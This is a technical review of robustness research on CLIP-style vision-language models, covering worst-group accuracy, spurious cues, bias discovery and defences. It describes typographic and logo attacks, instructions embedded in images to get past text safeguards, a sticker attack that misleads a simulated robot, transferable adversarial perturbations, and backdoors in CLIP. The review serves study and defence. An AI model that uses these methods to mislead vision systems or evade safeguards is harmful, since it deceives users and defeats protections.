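Larger contrastive models trained on more data usually do better on unfamiliar images. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning*, found that accuracy on ImageNet and its five shifted versions rose as models, datasets and training runs grew. Larger models also seem at first to resist a single misleading cue better, but when two cues are present at once, model size makes almost no difference.

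### Dividing the images into groups

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) tested image classifiers on four groups of CelebA images, split by hair colour and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A standard classifier was right on 94.8% of the test images overall but only 41.1% in its worst group. It had correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, so it had fitted the rare images without learning much that applied to new ones.

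UrbanCars adds a second cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built it by pasting a car and a smaller object onto a background. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as pickup trucks. The background may be an alley or a forest road, and the object a stop sign or a cow. Two car types, two kinds of background and two kinds of object make eight groups. In the training set, the background suits the car 95% of the time and so does the object, independently of each other. The table shows how a ResNet-50 trained on these images performed, with urban and country cars combined in each row:

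| Background | Object | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the car | Suits the car | 90.25% | about 99% |
| Doesn't | Suits the car | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Suits the car | Doesn't | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | 0.25% | 28.4% |

Either cue alone lowers the model's accuracy somewhat, but the two together make it wrong most of the time. Reducing the effect of one cue can also increase the effect of the other. With one existing remedy, the accuracy loss from an unsuitable object shrank from 11.2 points to 5.3, while the loss from an unsuitable background grew from 15.3 to 23.3.

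CLIP and its relatives are usually tested zero-shot, without training on the benchmark's images. The 95% correlation in UrbanCars therefore doesn't influence them, but a tendency for trucks to appear in front of fields in web images could. The lack of training on CelebA's mix of hair colour and gender also helps to explain why they do much better on that dataset than the classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained.

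### Why worst-group accuracy sets a floor

Suppose that a model classifies 10,000 photos of faces by hair colour, with these invented results:

| Group | Photos | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 1,300 | 1,170 | 90% |
| Blond men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Other women | 4,600 | 4,462 | 97% |
| Other men | 4,000 | 3,960 | 99% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,642 | 96.4% |

Worst-group accuracy is 50%. If someone now uses the model on a collection with equal numbers from each group, its overall accuracy falls to 84%. If half the photos show blond men and the rest show other men, it falls to 74.5%. No mixture can bring it below 50%. Write $a_g$ for the accuracy in group *g* and $q_g$ for the group's share of the new collection:

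$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g q_g\, a_g \;\ge\; \min_g a_g, \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

Average accuracy cannot be lower than accuracy on the worst group, and the two are equal only when every photo comes from that group. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that a CelebA classifier scored 95.3% with groups in their training proportions, 81.2% with the four groups in equal proportions, and 44.9% on the worst group alone.

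The 50% floor holds only if the kinds of photos within each group stay the same. Accuracy can fall below it if the new photos of blond men are darker or blurrier, or if a cue that wasn't used to define the groups becomes more or less common within one of them.

When the groups are demographic, worst-group accuracy connects robustness with fairness. Better accuracy for blond men makes the model less sensitive to changes in the mix of photos and reduces errors that the average hides. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) notes that a training method for group fairness has the same objective as the robust training of Sagawa and colleagues. But worst-group accuracy doesn't measure the gap between groups. A model that was right half the time for everyone would also score 50%. It also doesn't show the overall gap between men and women, which in the invented example favours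 men (97.8% against 95.5%) even though blond men are the group with the lowest accuracy.

### Model size across 194 models

In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published the largest test so far of how scale affects reliance on misleading cues. They took 194 models from OpenCLIP, a public repository of contrastive models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and training sets of 13 million to 12.8 billion pairs. All the models classified the images zero-shot. The team then computed Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and run from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order):

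| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars. Two models both scored about 83% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 86.4% and 31.2%. Guessing between the two car types would give 50%, so the weaker model was systematically wrong about one group.

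These correlations combine the effects of many differences, because larger models also tend to have more training data and finer patches. The team therefore looked for models that differed only in the size of the image encoder and found 11 such sets, with 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it did worse in 16, with an average loss of 0.6 points, so the raw correlation of 0.48 is probably due more to other differences that accompany size than to size itself.

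On UrbanCars the larger models lost 4.2 points on average, but 12 pairs rose, 13 fell and one didn't change. Individual changes ran from −48.0 to +35.2. The average also counts some models several times, since a set with four sizes contributes six pairs. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each set shows where the losses are:

| Model family and training data | Sets | Change in UrbanCars worst-group accuracy (points) |
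|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 1 | +5.6 |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 1 | +7.6 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 2 | +5.6, 0.0 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 2 | +5.9, −45.6 |
| SigLIP, WebLI | 2 | −24.8, −10.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 3 | −32.0, −4.8, −25.6 |

Every set of Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models got worse with size. These sets supply nine of the 26 pairs and lost 14.9 points on average, while the other 17 pairs gained an average of 1.5 points. It is therefore too broad to conclude that larger models rely more on misleading cues. Something about the larger SigLIP models may be responsible, and the other families show no consistent trend. Accuracy doesn't change steadily within a family either. In the LAION-2B set, it goes from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grow. The models in that set may also be imperfectly matched. *Large Scale OpenCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) mentions that the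 third size, as first released, had trained for only about a third as many epochs as the two smaller ones.

Swings this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests that each group has about 125 images. The standard error for a group that size is roughly 4 points.

The text prompts are a more serious worry. Sarridis and colleagues described country cars to the models as "truck", "jeep" and "pickup", but the cars listed for that class in the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* include more than 30 kinds of SUV, several minivans and an Aston Martin convertible. A model could classify a minivan as urban because it looks more like a sedan than a truck, regardless of the background. When the team repeated the test with 80 sentence templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05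 to 0.19, which is still weak but would be statistically significant with 194 models.

Bad labels can't be the whole explanation, however, because the benefit of size depends on the cues. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on images where both cues suited the car. This fell to 0.49 when only the background was wrong, 0.25 when only the object was wrong and 0.16 when both were. Larger models seem to be better at using context, which helps when the context is right. Processing images in finer detail also helped on UrbanCars. Moving from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches, with everything else matched, lowered scores by 6.8 points, and higher resolution raised them by 3.4. Neither change had a consistent effect on CelebA.

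### Is it the amount of data or the curation?

Dataset size predicted performance better than model size did, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars, or 0.49 with the 80 templates. Very weak models at the bottom of the range account for part of this correlation. Those trained on 13 million unfiltered pairs averaged 3.8% on ImageNet, so their 21.2% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars may come mostly from poor recognition in general rather than from misleading cues.

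Above a few hundred million pairs, the averages change much less with dataset size. Models trained on LAION-400M averaged 60.3% on UrbanCars, and those trained on LAION-2B averaged 62.2%. Models trained on DataComp's unfiltered pool averaged 62.0% with 1 billion pairs and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The average did rise for models trained on DFN, a collection that Apple researchers filtered with a specially trained network, from 62.8% with DFN-2B to 77.0% with DFN-5B. These averages cover different architectures, but in seven comparisons that changed only the training set, models trained on larger and curated datasets still tended to do better.

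Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered. The evidence doesn't support their claim that "curation alone" explains the 25-point gap.

Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileCLIP2*, made DFNDR-2B by adding machine-written captions to the well-chosen web pairs in DFN-2B and storing the embeddings that two existing CLIP models gave to each pair. They then trained new models to reproduce the similarities computed by those older models, a technique called distillation. The MobileCLIP2 models also have an unusual architecture designed to run quickly on phones. In a small-scale test with about 12 million pairs, switching from DataComp to DFN data raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.6% to 49.9%, and adding captions and distillation raised it to 63.0%. ImageNet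 doesn't test reliance on misleading cues, but the additions clearly had a large effect. On UrbanCars, models trained on plain DFN-2B averaged only 62.8%, so most of the 25 points appear only with the captions, distillation and new architecture.

The other side of the comparison is also doubtful, because CommonCrawl-2.5B was probably filtered. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie et al., 2023) describes a method for curating Common Crawl by matching captions to a list of concepts and limiting how often common ones can appear. Hugging Face's *metaclip-h14-fullcc2.5b* page describes a public model that applies this method to 2.5 billion Common Crawl pairs, and this looks like one of the models in the study. If so, the 25-point gap is between two curated datasets.

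DataComp offers a cleaner comparison, because its filtered and unfiltered sets come from the same pool:

| Training data | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 1 billion pairs | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| Filtered, about 1 billion pairs | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| Unfiltered, 12.8 billion pairs | 74.7% | 82.1% | 60.8% |

At equal size, filtering is associated with a 28-point gain on CelebA and no gain on UrbanCars. The models in each row differ in architecture, however, so the table is suggestive at best. A proper test would train one architecture on filtered and unfiltered image-text pairs from the same pool, with the same captions and compute, and evaluate the models on both benchmarks.

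### What the benchmarks leave out about people

UrbanCars says nothing about social bias. Its makers even ran a detector to remove images that contained people.

CelebA involves a demographic group, but the test measures only accuracy on hair colour. A model could score well and still link women with certain jobs or one ethnic group with crime. A low score for blond men also does not prove that gender is the cause. For instance, men's hair is usually shorter, and a model might recognise short blond hair less accurately regardless of gender.

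Tests designed for gender bias have the opposite problem. The men and women in their photos often appear with different objects and backgrounds, so some of what looks like a response to gender may be a response to the scene. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* altered such features in four widely used benchmarks, for example by masking objects, and found that even small changes distorted the bias scores. A high worst-group score on CelebA is therefore weak evidence of less stereotyping. Training on a larger dataset is also weak evidence, since association bias did not change in the 100-billion-pair experiment.

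### Finding cues that nobody listed

Group tests can also only test cues that someone has already thought of. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* points out that most test sets target cues learned by ImageNet models, which may differ from those in CLIP's own web data. The paper introduces CounterAnimal, a set of animal photos, to look for cues in CLIP's data. Some cues are found almost by accident, as when Li and colleagues noticed that watermarks lead models to label images as cardboard boxes.

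Other researchers start from a model's mistakes. In *RaVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) search regions of images for features that mislead a fine-tuned model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) applies the idea to generative models. The researchers collected errors on existing benchmarks and identified those that a misleading cue might explain. For each case, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, then kept the cases where removing the cue changed at least one model's accuracy by 30 points or more. A change that large is good evidence that the cue has an effect, but the method can find only cues that caused an error on some benchmark.

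SPELUNKA, published in October 2026, needs neither labels nor errors. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, start with a concept, such as "person", and a collection of photos that all fit it:

1. A captioning model describes each photo.
2. A language model extracts the objects and attributes from each description, and a clustering program merges synonyms.
3. The model under test ranks the photos by their similarity to the word "person".
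4. The program compares how often each attribute occurs among the top-ranked photos and in the whole collection.

If 30% of all photos show someone smiling but 50% of the top-ranked ones do, the model associates "person" with smiling. The team resampled the photos 1,000 times and reported only differences that were statistically reliable and, in most cases, larger than 5 points.

The captioning model may be biased too, but Parent and colleagues prove that this needn't reverse the result. Let α be the share of smiles that the captioner mentions and β the share of unsmiling faces that it wrongly describes as smiling. Then

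$$\text{observed difference} = (\alpha - \beta) \times \text{true difference}$$

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the 20-point difference in the example shrinks to 10 points but keeps its direction. The proof assumes that the captioner makes errors at the same rate in the top-ranked photos as in the rest. This assumption could fail if the two models share a weakness. For example, if the tested model ranks well-lit portraits higher and the captioner detects smiles more often in good light, SPELUNKA would report an association with smiling even if there were none.

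When the team searched FairFace for "person" using the encoder AIMv2, Asian women's share of the top results was 18.7 percentage points higher than their share of the collection, and Asian men's was 16.9 points higher. The team could not have found this with CelebA or UrbanCars. When they repeated the search on UTKFace, another collection of faces, 14 of the 15 associations that could be compared had the same direction, although several were much smaller. The exception was smiling, which a CLIP model trained on LAION ranked lower in FairFace and slightly higher in UTKFace.

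Parent and colleagues also tested how well the discovered attributes predict which photos a model will rank in its top 5%. Using 16 attributes, they obtained an average score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. High scores are easier to reach because the predictions and the rankings both use the tested model's own embeddings, but on jewellery photos the best competing method scored only 0.80 with the same advantage. A high score doesn't show that an attribute is misleading, so people reading SPELUNKA's results have to judge that themselves. For example, favouring necklaces in a search for "jewellery" may be harmless, but favouring one ethnic group in a search for "person" is not.

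## Why can words and logos in an image mislead the models?

A handwritten label can change how CLIP classifies an object, as Goh and colleagues discovered in 2021, the year of CLIP's release. According to *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026), CLIP classified a labelled object as the thing named on the label, whatever the object looked like. Researchers call this a typographic attack, in which someone places text in a scene or image and changes the model's answer about what the image shows. The attacker needs only pen and paper, whereas most pixel-level attacks require a computer to calculate the change.

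Text in an image can mislead the models because they learn to read it during training, where doing so lowers the loss. Web captions often repeat words that are visible in the image. A photo of a book cover may have the title as its alt-text, and a product photo may have the brand name. Few other captions in a training batch will contain the same title, so the model can easily match the photo to its caption by reading the title, without recognising anything else in the picture. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes the models' heavy reliance on text to such captions, citing *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2024).

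Reading the text in an image often helps a model, since the label on a bottle is good evidence of its contents. It causes errors when the text and the object disagree, because both influence the same image embedding. *QuISE* (2026) credits Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau with connecting the attacks to this mixing of written and visual concepts in 2022. In an example from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), a model is given a photo of a clock beside a note reading "taxi" and assigns a probability of 87.6% to "taxi" and 12.4% to "clock".

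### Handwritten notes

SCAM is a set of 1,162 photos of objects, each with an unrelated English word handwritten on a sticky note beside the object. Nine people took the photos with different phones, in homes, shops and streets. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including some that matter for driving, such as "no left turn". The researchers also made two edited versions of each photo. In one, they covered the writing with the colour of the note, and in the other, they replaced it with the same word in a standard computer font. Comparing the three versions separates the effect of the word from the effect of the note.

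Contrastive models had to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so guessing would give 50%. Across 99 models, average accuracy was 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word than with the blank note. With the computer font it was 36 points lower. These are four of the models:

| Encoder and training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Computer font |
|---|---|---|---|
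| CLIP, large, OpenAI's data | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| CLIP, large, DataComp's pool | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |
| CLIP, medium, LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| SigLIP, medium, WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

OpenAI's encoder labeled more images with the written word than with the object's name. Computer-generated and handwritten text had the same outcome on about 85% of images, averaged over the more accurate contrastive models, and Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that computer-generated text is a reliable substitute for handwriting in research. But given the 10-point difference between the two, tests with computer fonts probably overstate the danger from handwritten notes.

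Model size had no noticeable relation to the loss of accuracy. Training data mattered much more, and the pattern fits the explanation from captions. A medium-sized CLIP model trained on unfiltered pairs from DataComp's pool scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes. The same architecture scored only 71.2% when trained on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as highly similar. It scored 91.8% when the pairs were filtered by words in the caption, and 91.0% when they were filtered by image content. A CLIP filter can favour captions that repeat visible text, because CLIP gives those pairs high similarities. It's also possible that the CLIP-filtered data simply produced a more capable model, which could read the notes more easily.

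Finer patches may also increase the risk. In two CLIP models trained on LAION-2B with the same size of encoder, accuracy was 74.7% with 32-pixel patches and 69.2% with 16-pixel patches, though this is only one matched pair. Finer patches had improved worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, so a change that helps with one misleading cue can hurt with another. Larger notes also lowered accuracy, as one would expect if the models need to make out the letters.

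For generative models, Westerhoff and colleagues showed the same photos and asked which of two things the image depicted, again offering the object and the written word. The results varied widely:

| Generative model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
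| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

B stands for billions of parameters. LLaVA is an open model that connects a CLIP encoder to a language model, and all four versions use the same OpenAI encoder. That encoder scored only 33.9% alone, but the largest LLaVA model reached 84.9%, so the encoder's output must still contain enough information to identify most of the objects. LLaVA probably scores higher because it passes on the vectors for individual patches, while zero-shot classification uses a single embedding for the whole image.

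The largest models in the LLaVA 1.6 and Gemma families did much better than the smaller ones, but size alone isn't enough, since the 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the weakness in generative models comes from their encoders, but their test of this was inconclusive. When they replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better on SCAM and kept the language model and training data the same, robustness didn't clearly improve and overall performance fell. These generative models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current products.

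A generative model can also follow instructions written in an image. *QuISE* describes attacks that turn a harmful request into an image to get past safeguards on typed text, and others that replace the user's task with a different one.

### Unrelated words and logos

Text can mislead a model without naming the wrong answer. Qraitem and colleagues took words and graphics from a web dataset and pasted them onto photos, typically at a tenth of the image's size. They excluded text that exactly matched a class name. The models then had to predict a person's age or gender, whether someone was smiling, the model of an aircraft or the country in a photo. To make sure the pasted item hadn't just hidden something important, the researchers counted only images the model still classified correctly with a blank patch in the same place.

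The most effective items succeeded on up to 90% of images. For the class "senior", they included the misspelling "senors", the word "retirement" and medical symbols. For "Japan", they included the word "katsu" and red-and-white designs. Text worked best, followed by logos containing text and then graphics without text. Combining text with a graphic raised the success rate to close to 100% in some cases.

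Qraitem and colleagues attribute these effects to associations in web data, where advertising and branding put certain words and symbols next to certain subjects. They measured how the items change predictions, but not how often each item appears with a subject in the training data. Some graphics may instead mislead the models by resemblance. For example, a red-and-white logo looks a little like the Japanese flag. The 90% figure comes from items chosen because they were effective, so an ordinary logo on someone's shirt would usually have a much smaller effect.

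The age and gender results matter for fairness as well as security. If photos of one group contain more logos or watermarks than photos of another, an audit could mistake a model's response to those marks for a response to the people.

Items found with one model were up to 90% effective on another, so an attacker can prepare them without access to the target. The largest drop came when the target was SigLIP. Training on DataComp's filtered data instead of LAION-400M made the attacks only slightly less successful. Unlike in SCAM, larger encoders were more vulnerable to text, which Qraitem and colleagues attribute to their being better at reading. The two studies compare different sets of models and use different kinds of text, so their results don't establish whether size matters.

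One defence is to mention the added word or logo in the prompt. For a dog photo with the word "cat" on it, the class description becomes "a photo of a dog with cat written on it". For logos, a separate program has to find and describe them first, though LLaVA can produce the description itself. This defence reduced the attacks' success rates by up to 15%. It helped least against graphics without text, and text remained the most effective attack.

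### How the written word gets into the embedding

The CLIP encoders in this research are transformers, which process an image's patches together with one extra vector, the class token. After the last layer, the class token becomes the image embedding. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to every patch and to the class token, then adds the weighted sum of their contents to the class token.

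Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced written words through the encoder's layers. They pasted a wrong label onto each ImageNet photo and trained two simple classifiers on the class token after every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the pasted label. Accuracy for the object rose gradually, while accuracy for the label stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the encoder and ended above 99%.

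To find the heads responsible, they gave each head *h* a score for how much of its attention falls on text:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{text patches}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{all patches}} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

where $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the weight that the head gives to patch *t* of image *x*. A few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the medium-sized encoder. The written label became easy to recover from the class token only after those heads had acted.

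That timing alone wouldn't prove that the heads cause the errors, so Hufe and colleagues altered the heads' weights. Moving weight away from the patches made the attacks less effective, and moving it back made them more effective. The highest-scoring head also responded to text in ordinary ImageNet photos. It gave unusually high weight to the patches of some photos that contained watermarks or copyright notices.

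A high attention score shows where a head gets its information, but not what it passes on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published in July, measure both. They choose random directions in the space of a head's output and calculate how much each patch strengthens the output in that direction:

$$\text{attribution}_j = A_j\,(V_j - F), \qquad F = \sum_k A_k V_k$$

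Here $A_j$ is the attention weight on patch *j*, $V_j$ is the strength of the chosen direction in that patch, and *F* is the weighted average strength over everything the head attends to. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a patch with text and a patch without. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the text patch's attribution is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. If both strengths are 0.5, its attribution is zero, even though the head gives half its attention to the text. The heads to suppress are those whose positive attributions fall mainly on text.

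### Switching those heads off

Both methods stop the chosen heads from copying patch information into the class token, without retraining the encoder. Dyslexify tests the heads in order of their scores and switches off each one if doing so improves accuracy under attack. It stops before accuracy on ordinary photos falls by one percentage point, which leaves between 4.5% and 10.1% of an encoder's heads switched off. The July method compares the heads within each of the last layers and switches off those with unusually high scores, which takes under a minute per encoder.

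The table gives average accuracy for five CLIP encoders trained on LAION-2B. The first three columns of results come from sets of images with misleading words. Defense-Prefix, an older method, leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra token that goes before each class name in the text prompt.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Ordinary photos | Loss in word reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
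| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 54.8% | 81.5% | None |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 81.4% | Not measured |
| Dyslexify | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 8.6 to 30.5 points |
| July 2026 method | 71.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% | 81.0% | Not measured |

The July method gains more on average than Dyslexify and loses the same amount on ordinary photos. On the large encoder, however, Dyslexify did better on RTA-100 and PAINT. PAINT has only 110 images, so the average difference of 2.5 points there is weak evidence.

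The encoders altered by Hufe and colleagues lose little accuracy on ordinary photos but become much worse at reading. The team tested them on images of single words, where the task was to pick the right word from a list. With a short list, the medium-sized encoder fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the largest from 74.8% to 54.5%. The team advises against using these encoders where reading matters. Liu and colleagues did not run such a test in July, so it is not yet known whether their extra robustness comes with a larger or smaller loss of reading ability. Some loss is likely, since they suppress the same kind of head.

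Four months later, much the same team proposed a more selective version in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). It suppresses a head only when the head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text. With one way of choosing the heads, this reduced the average accuracy loss on ordinary photos from 1.0 points to 0.2, but lowered accuracy under attack by 0.5 to 5.6 points. This version doesn't solve the reading problem, because the heads would also switch off when the user wants to know about the text. The November paper leaves measuring that effect to future work.

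In some uses, a model is more useful without the ability to read text in images. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model adapted to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. On one dataset, adding misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on the unaltered images also rose slightly, to 84.4%.

A much simpler defence did even better than Dyslexify on ImageNet photos with pasted labels. Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find the words and then blurred them:

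| Defence | Average accuracy with pasted labels |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Dyslexify | 72.4% |
| Detect and blur text | 76.8% |

Blurring text changed accuracy on ordinary photos by at most 0.3 points. It adds a processing step for every image and depends on the text detector, which may detect clean computer fonts more reliably than handwriting on a crumpled note. But it leaves the encoder unchanged, so a developer can turn blurring off for tasks that involve reading. Neither approach targets logos without text.

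Suppressing heads helps generative models much less. Dyslexify protects only the class token, while models such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors, which can still carry the text to the language model. In July, Liu and colleagues therefore set the entire output of the selected heads to zero in seven generative models. Average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 0.0 to 1.7 points. In November, they tested one model with randomly chosen heads set to zero instead. This worked about as well on the easy and medium questions, and zeroing the selected heads gave only 28 more correct answers out of 3,166 on the hardest ones. The reading heads explain much of the problem in CLIP's image embedding, but there is little evidence that they explain it in generative models.

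### A household robot picks up the wrong object

Iranmanesh and Liu tested a typographic attack on a robot that fetches objects in a simulated home. They placed a sticker naming the requested object on the robot's route, so that the robot would reach it before the real object. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). It took the sticker itself in 37 of them and a knife in front of the sticker in the other three. In seven trials, it completed the task and delivered the wrong item.

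The robot accepted an object as its target if CLIP gave the image and the request a similarity above 0.28. Without stickers, real targets scored from 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects from 0.17 to 0.25. A sticker with the target's name could score as high as the target, so a higher threshold would have excluded both. Once a sticker passed, the robot saved the sticker's position on a map as the target's location and later returned there without checking again. In the 19 failed attacks, the sticker never passed the threshold, which Iranmanesh and Liu attribute to poor viewing angles and obstructions.

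These results show that a reading error can lead a robot to make a physical error, but the 67.8% doesn't estimate the risk from household robots in general. The robot's original object detector was not vulnerable to text, and the researchers added CLIP to represent other designs that rely on it. They also excluded most of the 1,199 available trials because the robot usually failed even without an attack. It completed the whole task in only 10 trials and everything except the final placement in another 49.

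Iranmanesh and Liu suggest that robots should confirm an object from several angles, treat images containing text with suspicion and check again just before grasping. They did not test these measures. A second check with the same encoder might have stopped the robot from picking up the knife, but it would probably have accepted the sticker again, because the word on it would still match the request.

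## How far can imperceptible changes to an image mislead the models?

Unlike a visible sticker that misleads a robot, adversarial perturbations change an image so slightly that people rarely notice. Yet an attacker with full access to a CLIP model can use them to bring its accuracy close to zero. Outsiders don't have that access to commercial chatbots, but perturbations computed on public encoders now often mislead the chatbots too. It is hard to say how often, because published success rates depend heavily on how researchers define success.

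### The attacker's problem

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, write out the attacker's search for the most damaging change δ within a limit ε for zero-shot classification. With CLIP's temperature τ included, it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\, g(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\, g(t_c))/\tau}}$$

where *f* is the image encoder, *g* is the text encoder, $t_c$ is the description of class *c*, and *y* is the correct class. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so the attacker is making that probability as small as the limit allows.

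With a limit of 4/255, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. With 1/255 the range is 119 to 121, and with 16/255 it is 104 to 136.

Such small steps are enough because there are so many values to change. A 224 × 224 image has 150,528, counting a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. In the earlier dog photo example, the attacker had to shift the balance between "dog" and "cat" by 0.04, an average of less than three ten-millionths per value. If every value had the same influence and the effects added up, random changes would mostly cancel out, while changes that all pushed in the attacker's direction would have about 388 times the effect (the square root of 150,528). Real encoders are more complicated, but this is roughly why a model can tolerate visible noise and still fail on a perturbation that nobody notices.

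### Aims and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong answer, often by picking a second image and giving the first one a similar embedding. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, state the targeted problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\; f_i(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

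where $f_1$ to $f_M$ are encoders that the attacker can run and "sim" is the similarity of two embeddings. Attackers can also pursue other aims within the same kind of limit, such as skewing the results of an image search by gender or race.

An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on other models and uses it on the target. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) distinguishes pure transfer, in which the attacker has no contact with the target beforehand, from a query-assisted version, in which the attacker first sends the target a limited number of images and learns from its written answers. Success rates from the query-assisted version therefore reflect an attacker who knows more about the target.

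These attacks all change only the model's input. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data or the weights so that the model behaves normally until an image contains a certain trigger. In *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026), backdoor attacks on undefended CLIP models succeeded about 98% of the time on average on ImageNet and on STL-10, a set of photos in ten classes. But the attacker has to do this before the model is deployed, whereas anyone who can submit an image can try a perturbation.

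### With full access, accuracy collapses

Wang and colleagues tested three of OpenAI's CLIP encoders on ImageNet. They used ten steps of projected gradient descent, a standard test attack, with a limit of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store:

| CLIP encoder | Original images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, 32-pixel patches | 57.8% | 0.2% |
| Medium, 16-pixel patches | 63.9% | 0.0% |
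| Large, 14-pixel patches | 68.1% | 0.6% |

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. The large encoder was the most accurate on original images, but this gave it almost no protection. Accuracy also collapsed beyond ImageNet. Across 16 datasets, including pets, aircraft, satellite images and tissue samples, the medium encoder with 16-pixel patches fell from an average of 63.6% to 1.0%. Where the classes are easy to tell apart, a few images were still classified correctly. On STL-10, the large encoder got 12.5% right, down from 99.4%.

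Wang and colleagues tried seven attacks on the medium encoder at 4/255. Some pushed the image towards a chosen wrong class, while others used no labels and only pushed the image's embedding away from its starting point. Each attack reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0.1% or less.

Robustness to unfamiliar images therefore doesn't predict robustness against an attacker. OpenAI's large CLIP encoder, once fine-tuned on ImageNet, beat the best person on LAION-C. But LAION-C applies the same distortions to every model, while an attacker designs perturbations to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. These results are also for models without any defence, and adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed images, can improve them.

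### Why an attack on one model works on another

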